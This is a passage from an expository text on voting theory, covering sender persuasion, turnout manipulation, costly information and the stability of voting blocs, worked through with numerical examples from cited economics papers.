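In the examples so far, nobody tried to mislead the voters. Heese and Lauermann consider an interested party, the sender, who knows the state and gives voters extra information. They prove that the sender can produce any result in each state, including the opposite of the informed majority decision. This does not require opposed preferences, so the pandemic restriction will serve as the example.

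The sender's scheme has a good version and a bad version, and voters don't learn which one is in use. In the good version, which has probability 1 − ε, every voter privately receives a true message, "high" or "low". In the bad version, almost every voter receives an empty message, but each has a small chance, ε², of receiving a false one. With 2n + 1 voters, the sender sets ε = 1/n.

Suppose there are 1,001 voters, so ε is 0.002. A fifth are partisans for the restriction, a fifth are partisans against it, and the rest are contingent. The contingent voters have an even prior and their own signals, which are right 75% of the time. A contingent voter who receives the message "high" can be almost certain that it is true, because the odds of high risk from the message alone are about 125 million to one.

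In the equilibrium that suits the sender, she votes for the status quo anyway, and so does every other contingent voter with that message. Those who receive "low" vote for the restriction, and those with empty messages follow their own signals. In the good version, support for the restriction is therefore 20% when the risk is high and 80% when it is low. In the bad version, it is about 65% when the risk is high and 35% when it is low. A tie is very unlikely in either version, but it is about 10⁷⁶ times more likely in the bad one, so a voter who imagines a tie concludes that her message is one of the rare false ones and votes against it. The result is wrong 99.8% of the time.

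The method resembles Mandler's case of doubtful evidence, except that here somebody designs the doubt. It asks surprisingly little of the sender:

- The sender must know the state, or at least have good evidence about it. If voters have equally accurate signals in both states, evidence as good as two voters' signals combined is enough to control the result as a function of that evidence.
- The messages must be private, and all of them must depend on which version is in operation. Public announcements have no effect in a large election, and neither do private messages that are independent of one another given the state.
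- Voters must believe that the sender is bound by the announced scheme with some small probability. With 1,001 voters, anything above 0.2% will do.
- The sender doesn't need to know the prior, the voters' preferences, the accuracy of their signals or the exact voting threshold.

Heese and Lauermann also calculate that, with only 11 voters, a sender can get one fixed alternative elected 93% of the time. *Persuasion in Elections when Voting is Costly* (Heese and Lauermann, 2024) shows that the same scheme can work when voting takes effort, provided voters' own signals are weak enough or partisans are few enough.

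The scheme demands much more of voters, who must understand it, work out what a practically impossible tie would imply, and act on that against odds of millions to one. Not every voter has to do this. In one of Heese and Lauermann's examples, the sender still succeeds when 40% of 199 voters follow their evidence. But in the example above, the right side wins if more than half of the contingent voters take their messages at face value.

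### An organiser who chooses the turnout

Someone who cannot control what voters hear may still control how many of them vote. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2020), in *Manipulated Electorates and Information Aggregation*, study an organiser who knows the state and wants the same policy in every state. The voters all want the policy that fits the state. Each recruited voter has a private signal about the state but doesn't know how many others are voting.

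Turnout alone can mislead voters. Suppose the organiser always wants the restriction, and recruits 41 people if the risk is high and 1,151 if it is low. High and low risk are equally likely beforehand, and signals are right 80% of the time in both states. Everyone votes for the restriction after a high-risk signal (h) and tosses a coin after a low-risk signal (l), so expected support is 90% when the risk is high and 60% when it is low. The restriction passes almost every time in both states.

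A voter who sees l weighs three pieces of evidence. The organiser recruited her, which favours low risk by 28 to 1 because 28 times as many people vote in that state. Her vote matters only if the others are tied, and a tie favours high risk by about 111 to 1 because 40 people are much more likely to tie than 1,150, even though the 40 have more lopsided opinions. The first two together favour high risk by about 4 to 1. Her own signal favours low risk by 4 to 1, so she is indifferent and may as well toss the coin. A voter who sees h strictly prefers the restriction.

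The example takes the recruitment plan as given. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, the organiser chooses the plan and pays for each recruit. In a 2014 draft, they find that as the cost per recruit approaches zero, there are equilibria in which a perfectly informed organiser gets the same policy in both states.

The organiser does not have to influence anyone's beliefs about the facts or send any voter a false message, but must know the state and control turnout on a large scale. Voters must also not find out the turnout, because a voter who knew that 1,150 others were voting would know that the risk was low. The danger is therefore greater where people cannot easily see how many others are taking part, as in a petition or a consultation, than in a national election with published turnout.

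### When voters must work for their information

A minority can also win because its members put more effort into learning what is good for them. Heese (2022), in *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests*, studies two groups of voters with opposed preferences. Each voter chooses how accurate her signal will be. A signal that is right with probability 1/2 + x costs xᵈ/d, where d > 1 determines how fast the cost rises.

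In his main example, some members of each group lean towards the reform and an equal number lean towards the status quo. No evidence they would be willing to gather could change their minds, so they gather none and their votes cancel out. The rest have no leaning and gather a little. The group that gains more accuracy in total has the higher expected vote in both states.

A voter stops acquiring information when the cost of a little more accuracy equals her stake times the tiny chance that her vote decides the result, so her accuracy x is proportional to her stake raised to the power 1/(d − 1). With d = 2, doubling the stake doubles her accuracy. A minority of one third can then match the majority in a large electorate if each of its members has twice as much at stake as a majority voter. With d = 3, accuracy grows only with the square root of the stake, so each minority member needs four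 times as much at stake.

The effect is strong even in an electorate of 31. The majority would always win if everyone knew the state, but Heese calculates that when d = 2 and nobody has a leaning, it wins 65% of the time if stakes are equal, 50% if the minority's stakes are twice as high and 21% if they are four times as high.

This isn't obviously a fault. The informed majority decision gives every voter equal weight, so a rule that sometimes lets a minority win when it has far more to lose may do more good overall. But the same equilibrium also favours a group whose members can get information easily, such as insiders on a committee, and one whose members agree about what is probably true. These advantages are harder to defend. The outcome isn't certain either, because the example has two other equilibria in which people acquire less information. In one of them, voters act as if they could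 not get information, and their prior beliefs decide the election.

### Good equilibria beside the bad ones

Defenders of large elections can point out that in most of these failures a better equilibrium also exists. Ann, Bella and Carol could each vote for the reform whenever they don't know whether they would gain or lose from it. Only someone who knew that she would lose would then vote against it, so an uninformed voter whose vote would break a tie would know that she would gain. The reform would always pass, and each voter's expected payoff would be 1/3 instead of about 0.003. Ali and colleagues prove that the better policy wins in some equilibrium whenever private information is scarce enough.

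The school tax example with 1,000 people also has a good equilibrium, in which uninformed Hill residents vote for the tax and uninformed Lake residents vote against it. The tax then fails by about 640 votes to 360 wherever the school goes. Heese and Lauermann prove that even with the sender's scheme in place, some equilibrium gives the decision that a majority would make if informed.

The bad equilibria in these three cases also fail the group test from the previous section. The three women would all gain by changing their plans together, and so would the contingent voters who vote against true messages. The Lake residents, who lose in both states, could defeat the tax by voting against it as a bloc.

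Ali and colleagues still consider it a strong assumption that a large electorate will coordinate on the good equilibrium, particularly if voters cannot confer before some of them learn more. Heese and Lauermann add that the sender's equilibrium is more robust in one way. Even a voter who expects everyone else to follow their evidence honestly expects a landslide if the messages are true, so she takes a tie as a sign that her own message is false and votes against it. To follow her message in the good equilibrium, she would need to know a lot about the rest of the electorate.

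In some cases there is no good equilibrium to coordinate on. Suppose the school tax needs only 35% of the vote, and support would drop below that if voters were unsure of the site. Informed voters would pass it in both states, with 40% if the school is going to Lake and 55% if it is going to Hill. But if everyone votes as if the school were going to Lake, support is about 40%, and very slightly lower when it is really going to Hill. The vote is then closer to the threshold when the site is Hill, so a tie is evidence for Hill, which contradicts the voters' assumption. If everyone votes as if it were going to Hill, a tie is evidence for Lake. The only remaining equilibria are those in which voters stay unsure, and Bhattacharya shows that in every one of them the tax fails in at least one state.

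In his model this can happen only if the uncertain alternative needs less than half the vote. That is rare for a proposal but common for a status quo protected by a supermajority rule. For example, a treaty that needs 65% fails if 35% vote against it, and rejection may be the alternative with uncertain consequences. Informed voters would then reject the treaty in both states, but in every equilibrium it passes in at least one of them.

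## Whether an organised minority can change the winner

In the last section, majorities lost even though nobody organised the minority. Organising a minority helps it only if its members have a real choice about how to vote. Partisans have no such choice, so they gain nothing by uniting, even if they make up 49% of the electorate. But a bloc of voters with opposed preferences, who can choose how to vote, can overturn the informed majority decision with 30% of the vote, or with much less if the evidence is weak.

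### Why partisans gain nothing by uniting

In the pandemic restriction example, a camp that opposes the restriction in both states cannot gain by changing its plans together, because all its members already vote against it, as Han and colleagues point out in their proof.

The size of the camp makes no difference as long as it falls short of a majority. Suppose that 49% of voters are partisans against the restriction, 51% are contingent voters with the 0.9 and 0.4 signals, and a simple majority decides. The contingent voters can still get the right result. If they always vote for the restriction after h and vote for it 94% of the time after l, its expected support is

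0.51 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.94) ≈ 50.7% if the risk is high, and

0.51 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.94) ≈ 49.2% if the risk is low.

In an electorate of a million, those margins are about 7,000 and 8,000 votes, and chance rarely moves the total by more than a few hundred. Nearly half the electorate loses whenever the risk is high, and no leader could help them, because they all already vote against the restriction.

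Partisans can sometimes gain by trading votes with contingent voters, as in the cycle described earlier. But if contingent voters make up a fixed share of the electorate, the gain shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

### When other voters misjudge the partisans

The contingent voters in these examples know how many partisans there are, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume the same in their model of abstention. In their numerical example, every 100 people include 36 partisans of the status quo, 28 partisans of the restriction and 36 contingent voters, of whom 3.6 know the state. The uninformed contingent voters cast eight votes for the restriction to cancel the status quo's lead, so the informed ones decide the result.

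Feddersen and Pesendorfer do not consider what happens if the voters have the shares wrong, but the arithmetic is short. Let the true shares be 40% and 24%, while the uninformed still cancel a lead of only eight points. Per 100 people, the votes are then:

| | Restriction | Status quo |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 24 + 8 + 3.6 = 35.6 | 40 |
| Low risk | 24 + 8 = 32 | 40 + 3.6 = 43.6 |

The status quo wins in both states, although an informed electorate would pass the restriction by 60 votes to 40 when the risk is high. The uninformed voters could have prevented this by casting about 16 votes, but they cast eight and the other 24.4 abstained.

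The result is still right in both states if the error is smaller than the informed share, which in this example means a true lead between 4.4 and 11.6 points. If 30% of the contingent voters were informed instead of 10%, the result would be right despite an error of up to 10.8 points, and the restriction would pass in the high-risk case above.

A partisan camp can therefore gain by looking weaker than it is. If four in every 100 people tell pollsters they favour the restriction and then vote against it, they produce exactly the error in the table. Looking stronger would backfire, because if the camps were really equal at 32% each and the uninformed still cast their eight votes, the restriction would pass in both states, by 43.6 to 32 and by 40 to 35.6.

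Organisers can also change the winner by raising turnout, because not all partisans vote. Suppose half of each camp usually turns out, so that partisans favour the status quo by 18 votes to 14, and the uninformed cast four votes for the restriction to cancel that lead. If a campaign then brings out three quarters of the status quo's partisans, they cast 27 votes, and the restriction loses by 27 to 21.6 even when the risk is high. This works only if the campaign is a surprise, because uninformed voters who expected it would cast 13 votes for the restriction instead of four, and the informed would again decide the result.

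In all these cases the partisans vote as they always would. They win because other voters misjudge how many partisans will vote, and they would lose if the contingent voters learned the true number in time.

### The majority's safest plan

Voters with opposing preferences can change the result even when everyone knows the size of each group. In the school tax example, suppose every voter lives in Hill or Lake, and Hill has the majority. Hill residents want the tax if the school is going to Hill (state H), and Lake residents want it if the school is going to Lake (state L). Deng and colleagues ask how large the majority must be to get the result it wants when either group can vote as a bloc.

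In one example, P(h|H) = 0.75 and P(h|L) = 0.5. Signal h suggests the school is going to Hill, but half of the residents see h even when it is going to Lake.

Hill needs a plan that works whatever Lake does. At worst, every Lake resident votes against the tax when Hill wants it and for the tax when Hill does not. Hill's own votes for the right side must then exceed half of all votes cast, in both states. The safest plan therefore maximises the smaller of two shares: the share of Hill residents who vote for the tax in H, and the share who vote against it in L. Here are three plans that Hill could use:

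| Hill's plan | For the tax in H | Against the tax in L | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow signals | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| For with probability 5/8 after h and 1/3 after l | 55.2% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| For with probability 0.8 after h, always against after l | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The last plan is the best possible. The two shares must be equal in the best plan, because otherwise Hill could shift some votes to raise the smaller one. The vote after one of the signals must also be certain. If residents voted randomly after both signals, they could move both probabilities further from one half in the same proportion, and both margins over 50% would grow in that proportion until one of the votes became certain. The certain vote follows the signal that is rarer overall, which here is l.

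With a certain vote against the tax after l, and a vote for it with probability β after h, the two shares are equal when

β × P(h|H) = 1 − β × P(h|L), so β = 1 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.8.

Let M be the share of Hill that this plan guarantees to the right side. If h is the more common signal overall,

M = P(h|H) / [P(h|H) + P(h|L)],

which is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 in the example. If l is more common, M = P(l|L) / [P(l|L) + P(l|H)].

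The formula for β is the same as in the swing-voter argument, where all voters shared a goal and a tie had to be about equally likely in both states. So if Hill's residents voted among themselves and each imagined a tie, they would arrive at the plan that best protects them against an opposing bloc.

### The size of majority that is safe

If Hill has a share α of the electorate, its safest plan gives the right side at least αM of all votes. Hill is safe if αM exceeds one half, so the cutoff is

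α > 1 / (2M).

In the example, the cutoff is 1/1.2, or 5/6. A majority of 85% gives the right side 0.85 × 0.6 = 51% of all votes, so the other 15% cannot change the winner. Deng and colleagues prove that above the cutoff, an approximate strong equilibrium exists (no group can gain more than a tiny amount by leaving it) and that every such equilibrium produces the informed majority decision in a large electorate.

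The electorate has to be large if the majority is close to the cutoff. With 1,000 voters and a majority of 85%, Hill casts an average of 510 votes for the right side, and chance will often take that number below 500. If all of Lake votes against the tax, the tax fails about a quarter of the time when the school is going to Hill. With 100,000 voters, it would almost never fail.

Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, write the cutoff in a way that makes its meaning easier to see. When h is more common, it is

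1/2 + P(h|L) / [2 × P(h|H)].

The ratio P(h|L)/P(h|H) is close to zero if h is strong evidence and close to one if h is nearly worthless. When l is more common, the formula uses P(l|H)/P(l|L) instead. It turns out that the more common signal is always the weaker evidence of the two, so the cutoff depends on how weak the weaker signal is. Applied to the signals used so far, the formula gives:

| Signals | M | Majority needed |
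|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time in both states | 0.80 | 62.5% |
| P(h\|H) = 0.9, P(h\|L) = 0.4 | 0.69 | 72% |
| P(h\|H) = 0.75, P(h\|L) = 0.5 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Right 60% of the time in both states | 0.60 | 83% |
| P(h\|H) = 0.8, P(h\|L) = 0.6 | 0.57 | 87.5% |
| Right 51% of the time in both states | 0.51 | 98% |

Condorcet's theorem holds even when signals are right only 51% of the time, provided that enough people vote. But with signals this weak, an organised group of 2% is enough to threaten the result, and a larger electorate does not help. Deng and colleagues also design a different procedure with a somewhat lower cutoff, 80% in their example.

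They do not analyse electorates that also contain partisans, which they leave to later work. But if the two partisan camps are equal in size, their votes cancel and the same cutoff applies to the contingent voters alone. Suppose 40% of voters always support the tax, 40% always oppose it, 16% are contingent voters in Hill and 4% are contingent voters in Lake. Hill then has 80% of the contingent voters, which is below 5/6. Its safest plan gives the tax 40 + 9.6 = 49.6% of the vote when the school is going to Hill, so Lake's contingent voters, only 4% of the electorate, can change the winner by all voting against the tax.

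### How a smaller bloc wins in one state

Now suppose Hill has 70% of the vote, Lake has 30% and there are no partisans. Hill uses its safest plan, while half of Lake's residents always vote for the tax and half against it. In each state, the right side gets 42% of all votes from Hill and 15% from Lake, for a total of 57%.

If Lake's residents all vote against the tax instead, it gets only Hill's 42% when the school is going to Hill, and it fails. Lake's residents then avoid paying for a school in the other district. They lose nothing when the school is going to Lake, because the tax was going to fail in that case anyway. They could also all vote for the tax, which would then pass with 28% + 30% = 58% when the school is going to Lake.

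Both moves work because they ignore Lake's evidence. If Lake's residents used their evidence as well as they could, always voting for the tax after l and 20% of the time after h, 60% of them would vote for the side they want in each state. But Hill has more people doing the same thing in the opposite direction, and would win with 54% in both states. Lake has too few votes to win in both states, but if it gives up on one, all 30% can vote for the side they want in the other. Han and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to any departing group. To defeat the tax in H, its members should all vote against it. To pass the tax in L, they should all vote for it. If neither plan changes the winner, no other way of voting will.

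If Lake's residents unite against the tax, they vote exactly like partisans. Hill could easily deal with 30% of partisans against the tax if it knew about them in advance, but Lake can choose which kind of partisan to imitate after Hill has settled on a plan. A true partisan has only one sensible plan, whereas Han and colleagues show in the same paper that a Lake resident has many plans that no other plan always matches or beats. These include any plan that always supports the tax after l or always opposes it after h, so it can make sense for her to support the tax whatever the evidence, or to oppose it whatever the evidence.

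### Why no plan lasts

Hill can recover from Lake's move. If all of Lake opposes the tax, Hill's residents can vote for it more often. But the new plan leaves them open to the opposite move, and the two districts can go on answering each other indefinitely:

| Hill votes for the tax | Lake | Tax's share in H | Tax's share in L | Who gets its way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time after h, never after l | Splits evenly | 57% | 43% | Hill in both states |
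| The same | All against | 42% | 28% | Lake in H |
| Always after h, 24% of the time after l | All against | 57% | 43% | Hill in both states |
| The same | All for | 87% | 73% | Lake in L |
| 46% of the time after h, never after l | All for | 54% | 46% | Hill in both states |
| The same | All against | 24% | 16% | Lake in H |

From the last row, Hill goes back to the plan in the third row and the chase continues.

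Deng and colleagues prove that no choice of plans would end it. The first step of their proof shows that Hill can always restore the right result if it knows what Lake is doing. Hill voters who make up 30% of the electorate vote the opposite way to Lake's 30% after each signal, so these two groups together split evenly in both states. The remaining Hill voters, 40% of the electorate, use the safest plan, and 60% of them support the right side, which therefore gets 30 + 24 = 54% of the vote. The same method works whenever Hill has a majority, although the margin is very thin when that majority is small. So if a set of plans often gives the wrong result, Hill can gain by changing its plan.

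In the second step, suppose the plans almost always give the right result. Below the cutoff, Hill's votes for the right side make up at most half of the total in at least one state. If Lake abandons these plans and unites against Hill in that state, it can win there at least half the time, so it gains. Since every set of plans either often gives the wrong result or almost never does, no strong equilibrium exists.

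Approximate strong equilibrium doesn't help either, because the gains a group can make do not shrink as the electorate grows. In a model with whole-number payoffs, Deng and colleagues put the gain at about a quarter of the prior probability of the less likely state. If both states are equally likely, some group can always gain about an eighth of a point.

Whichever district changes its plan last gets what it wants, and the theory does not determine which one that will be, so the minority will not necessarily win. Lake's task is simpler in some respects, because "vote no" is an easy instruction to follow. But Lake has to keep its plan secret from Hill, which is hard when the bloc is 30% of the electorate. Hill's residents could respond to a public campaign against the tax just by following their signals. The tax would then get 0.7 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the vote when the school is going to Hill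 and 35% when it is not.

If no one organises the minority, the majority may be safe, because the same 70–30 electorate has a Bayes Nash equilibrium that gives the right result. If everyone has equal stakes in the two states, Hill's residents vote for the tax about 89% of the time after h and never after l, while Lake's vote for it after l and against it after h. The right side then gets about 54% in both states, and no single resident can gain by voting differently. But if all of Lake votes against the tax, the tax gets only about 47% in H and loses. So a good plan can pass the one-voter test even though a group would overturn it, whereas the plans that passed in earlier examples were bad ones that a group would reject.

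*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) notes that the departing group in such arguments is typically everyone of one type. It treats this as a reason to study smaller groups, since few organisations can direct 30% of an electorate.

### Recruiting from the other side

Lake's organiser might also try to win over some of Hill's residents. The districts want opposite things in each state, but people decide on a pact before they know the state, so residents of both may agree to one. Deng and colleagues give an example with two Hill residents and one Lake resident, who have the same signals as before and think the two sites equally likely. A Hill resident gets 1 if the tax passes and the school is going to Hill, and 5 if it fails and the school is going to Lake. A Lake resident gets 1 if it passes and the school is going to Lake, and 5 if it fails and the school is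 going to Hill. All other outcomes are worth 0.

Suppose all three vote for the tax after signal h and against it after signal l. It passes 84% of the time in state H and 50% of the time in state L. If they agree to ignore their signals and each vote for it one third of the time, it passes 26% of the time in both states. Each Hill resident gains about 0.31 and the Lake resident about 1.34. They can agree because all three mind an unwanted tax much more than they value a wanted one.

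Deng and colleagues prove that no such pact can bring anybody a substantial gain in a large electorate above the cutoff. Hill's residents already get what they want almost every time, so they would accept only tiny changes in the result, which would do little for Lake. Below the cutoff, Lake's organiser does not need help from Hill's residents.

### Whether the bloc would hold together

Strong equilibrium counts every threat by a group, even if some members would go back on it. Coalition-proof equilibrium ignores such threats, and Lake's residents might well disagree. Retired people in Lake may care most about not paying for a school in Hill, so they would rather win in H, while parents may care most about getting a school in Lake, so they would rather win in L. Under coalition-proof equilibrium, the bloc's threat to vote against the tax therefore counts only if the parents would keep to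 the agreement.

There seems to be no published answer. Deng and colleagues use only strong equilibrium, and Han's 2026 dissertation studies strong equilibrium and a version of it that limits the size of the group. But the 70–30 example is simple enough to work through.

The definition in *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) requires testing the smallest groups first, then larger ones. The first test is therefore whether a single Lake resident would keep to the bloc's agreement. If the bloc has agreed to oppose the tax, the tax is expected to get 42% of the vote in H and 28% in L, so a tie is far more likely in H. A resident who imagines a tie will therefore conclude that the school is going to Hill, and vote against the tax as agreed. If the bloc has agreed to support the tax, it is expected to get 72% in H and 58% in L. A tie then suggests that the school is going to Lake, so she votes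 for the tax. The swing-voter argument, which caused problems for voters with a common goal, thus gives each member of this bloc a reason to vote as agreed.

A larger group of defectors may change the result only in the state where they don't want it changed. If the bloc opposes the tax, the tax gets 28% in L, so the parents need to add more than 22 points to pass it there. Suppose they have 20 of Lake's 30 points. If they all switch, the tax gets 48% in L and still fails, but it rises to 62% in H and passes. They lose the result they wanted in H and gain nothing in L, so they do better to keep the agreement. They would break it only if they had more than 22 points.

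The same figure applies if the bloc supports the tax, because the retired residents then need more than 22 points to bring support down from 72% to below half in H. With fewer, they can at most make the tax fail in L, which they don't want either. Since Lake has only 30 points, the parents and the retired residents cannot both have more than 22. At least one of the two united moves will therefore hold, and everyone in Lake prefers either of them to losing in both states.

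This does not depend on the numbers chosen. The two groups of defectors would together need Lake's 30 points plus the difference between Hill's votes for the tax in H and in L, here 42 − 28 = 14. This total exceeds Lake's share as long as Hill's residents are more likely to support the tax when the school is coming to them. Hill's replies are also stable, since they give all of Hill's residents what they want almost every time.

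Below the cutoff, coalition-proofness appears to rule out every set of plans, as strong equilibrium does, because one of the two districts always has a worthwhile departure that its members would keep to. This argument is not a full proof, since it assumes a very large electorate and ignores tiny gains. The cycle among a handful of voters in an earlier section ended differently because, unlike anyone in Lake, a partisan had to promise to vote against her own interest, and she would have broken that promise.

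### Tossing a coin and sharing evidence

The chase resembles the three-player coin game in which Moreno and Wooders found an equilibrium once two of the players could both follow the same coin toss. Lake's leader could similarly toss a coin on the morning of the election to decide whether to tell everyone in Lake to vote for the tax or against it, so that Hill would not know which vote to prepare for.

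Below the cutoff, no plan protects Hill against both instructions, so it will lose either in H when Lake opposes the tax or in L when Lake supports it. If the two sites are equally likely, each of these cases occurs a quarter of the time, so the informed majority decision wins at most 75% of the time, however large the electorate. Even if joint coin tosses allowed the two districts to reach an equilibrium, that equilibrium could not reliably give the right result.

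Even with coin tosses, a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proves this with three players who vote on how to divide five coins and get nothing unless two of them agree. From any starting arrangement, some pair can make a deal that both will keep. This instability comes from changing alliances among three players, whereas the school tax has only two sides.

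Lake would be much stronger if its members could meet after receiving their signals. *Coalition-Proof Communication Equilibria* (Einy and Peleg, 1992) studies groups that plan their departures at this stage. In the school example, a hundred Lake residents who compared their signals could identify the site with more than 99% accuracy, since about 75 of them would have seen h in one state and about 50 in the other. They could then tell the rest of the district how to vote. Parents and retired residents would have nothing to dispute, because everyone in Lake agrees once the site is clear.

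Against Hill's safest plan, Lake's 30% of the voters would now defeat the other 70% in both states. The tax would fail with 42% when the school was going to Hill and pass with 58% when it was going to Lake. Hill could change its plan to protect itself in one state, but not in both. Above the cutoff, Hill would be safe even from a minority that knew the site for certain, because the guarantee of αM holds however Lake votes. Below the cutoff, Hill's residents would have to find out the site themselves, and they would then win by 70 votes to 30.

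## How large a coordinated bloc must be

In the 70–30 example, no voting plan was stable because all of Lake could change their votes together. In a city of 100,000 voters, that means 30,000 people acting on one secret instruction. A test that allows for such a coalition rejects every plan, so it cannot predict what voters will do. The one-voter test allows too little coordination, since neighbours, congregations and trade unions do act together. Han calls the choice between no coordination and unlimited coordination too coarse. He cites research suggesting that mental effort, the difficulty of communicating and lost efficiency all limit the size of coordinated groups.

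### Equilibrium against groups of limited size

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* proposes a test between Bayes Nash equilibrium and strong equilibrium. A set of voting plans passes if no group of at most k voters can change its plans so that no member loses and at least one gains. The test is the same as Bayes Nash equilibrium when k = 1 and strong equilibrium when k is the whole electorate. In a large electorate, it is easier to express k as a share of all voters.

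The paper also defines a more cautious version, in which a departure counts only if members would not expect to lose, whichever signal they received. In its example, 100 workers label images and earn more when their labels match other people's. Some of them can agree in advance to always give the same label, so their labels match one another's but often differ from honest workers'. By the paper's formulas, a group of 28 gains on average, but the group needs 45 members before a worker who sees evidence for the other label no longer expects to lose by hiding it.

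Both versions give the same result for Lake's united moves. If a bloc defeats the tax when the school is going to Hill (state H) and changes nothing when it is going to Lake (state L), each member expects to gain from the move whichever signal she sees, because either signal leaves H possible.

### What determines the size

Han and colleagues (2025) apply an approximate version of the test, which ignores tiny gains, to two groups with opposed preferences. They prove that when the majority is below the cutoff for unlimited coalitions, there is a limit on how large a bloc can be tolerated. Some plan that almost surely gives the right result in a large electorate withstands every bloc below the limit, but no such plan withstands a bloc at the limit. They exclude plans that a voter could never have reason to prefer, such as a Lake resident voting as if she lived in Hill.

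Suppose that 60% of voters live in Hill, 40% live in Lake, and signals are right 80% of the time in both states. The cutoff for unlimited coalitions is 62.5%, so Hill is just below it. If everyone follows her signal in her own district's interest, the tax gets

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% if the school is going to Hill, and

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44% if it is going to Lake.

Han and colleagues identify three forces that determine how large a bloc this plan can withstand:

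- The gap between the tax's shares in the two states is 12 points. The 50% line has to fall inside this gap, so a wider gap leaves more room for safety. Hill's residents widen it by responding to their signals, and Lake's residents narrow it by responding in the opposite way.
- The two margins are balanced, at six points each. If they were unequal, a bloc could attack in the state with the smaller one.
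- Lake's residents already vote mostly for the side they want. In H, each of them opposes the tax 80% of the time, so by always opposing it she takes away only 0.2 of a vote on average.

The bloc therefore needs 6/0.2 = 30% of the electorate, or three quarters of Lake, to remove six points, and no plan works with a smaller bloc at this majority.

A very different plan does equally well. Suppose all of Lake votes for the tax, while Hill's residents vote for it slightly less than five sixths of the time after h and never after l. The tax then gets about 80% in H and just under 50% in L. The margin in L is tiny, but Lake's residents cannot overturn the result there because they already cast all their votes for the tax. In H each of them can take away a whole vote, but defeating the tax would take about 30% of the electorate.

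The plan in which everyone follows her signal is more believable. It also passes the one-voter test if the prior is even and the stakes are equal, because a tie is then equally likely in both states. In the other plan, a tie would almost always mean that the school was going to Lake. A Hill resident who imagined a tie would therefore vote against the tax even after seeing h. If all of Hill did so, the tax would fail in both states with 40% of the vote.

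### When the majority is narrow

With a majority of 51%, the tax gets 50.6% of the vote in H and 49.4% in L when voters follow their signals. A bloc of 3% can then change the winner, since 0.6/0.2 = 3.

Hill is much safer if Lake's residents ignore their signals and split evenly, with 24.5% of the electorate always voting for the tax and 24.5% always voting against it. Their votes cancel, so the whole gap comes from Hill's residents, who follow their signals. This gap is 0.51 × 0.6 = 30.6 points wide, or 15.3 points on each side of one half. A Lake resident who switches sides now changes a whole vote, so the tolerable bloc is 15.3% of the electorate.

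With 80% accuracy, the tolerable bloc is 3 × (α − 0.5) when Hill's share α is between 5/9 and 62.5%, and 0.3 × α when it is smaller. These formulas give:

| Hill's share | Tolerable bloc, share of all voters | Tolerable bloc, share of Lake | If everyone follows her signal, share of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| 55% | 16.5% | 37% | 15% |
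| 51% | 15.3% | 31% | 3% |
| Approaching 50% | 15% | 30% | 0% |

In their charts, Han and colleagues show the largest tolerable bloc jumping from 37.5% to 100% of the electorate as the majority passes the cutoff. The jump is less dramatic than it looks because Lake residents make up 37.5% of the electorate at the cutoff, and any larger bloc would have to include Hill residents, who have no reason to join.

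They also emphasise that the tolerable bloc does not shrink to zero as the majority approaches one half, and conclude from this that a bare majority can still get its way in a stable outcome if the minority is unorganised. That is true, but the 15% describes the equilibrium that suits Hill best, in which nearly half the electorate ignores evidence that would help them. Each Lake resident would do very slightly better by following her signal, and the plan passes the approximate test only because one person's gain is negligible. If all of Lake's residents followed their signals, a 3% bloc would be enough at a majority of 51%. At a majority of 60% the two figures are the same, so the tolerable bloc of 30% does not rely on Lake's residents voting against their own interests.

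More accurate signals help the majority in two ways, by lowering the cutoff and by raising the tolerable bloc below it. For signals that are equally accurate in both states, the formulas give:

| Signals right | Majority safe from any bloc | Tolerable bloc, 60% majority | Tolerable bloc, 51% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | above 83% | 6% | 5.1% |
| 70% | above 71% | 13.3% | 10.2% |
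| 80% | above 62.5% | 30% | 15.3% |
| 90% | above 56% | any size | 20.4% |

### Signals that lean one way

When signals are more accurate in one state than in the other, the formula has up to four parts. Let Δ = P(h|H) − P(h|L), and suppose that P(h|H) is no larger than P(l|L). (If it is larger, swap H with L and h with l.)

| Part | Hill's share α | Tolerable bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | from 1/[2P(l\|L)] to the cutoff | Δ / [2P(l\|L)] |
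| Steep | from α′ to 1/[2P(l\|L)] | Δ(α − ½) / P(h\|L) |
| Non-linear | from 1/[1 + 2P(l\|L) − P(h\|H)] to α′ | Δ / D |
| Tail | from ½ to 1/[1 + 2P(l\|L) − P(h\|H)] | Δα / 2 |

Here

D = 4√{2[1 − αP(l|H)][1 − 2αP(l|L)]P(l|H)P(l|L)} + 2P(l|H) + 4P(l|L) − 8αP(l|H)P(l|L),

and α′ is the majority share at which the steep and non-linear formulas meet. If the upper end of the tail is not above one half, there is no tail and the non-linear part continues down to one half. With equally accurate signals, the flat and non-linear parts each shrink to a single point.

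The cutoff is the same as for unlimited coalitions. It has two formulas, and which one applies depends on whether P(l|L) is at least as large as P(h|H). The 2025 version misprints this condition as a comparison of P(l|L) with P(l|H). P(l|L) is always larger than P(l|H) in the model, so readers who followed the misprint would always use the formula meant for cases where l is the more common signal. For the school tax signals, with P(h|H) = 0.75 and P(h|L) = 0.5, that formula gives a cutoff of 75% instead of 83%. Han's dissertation gives the correct comparison, which matches the theorem of Deng and colleagues.

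Han's main numerical example has P(h|H) = 0.7 and P(l|L) = 0.8. The cutoff is 68.75%, and the four parts work as follows.

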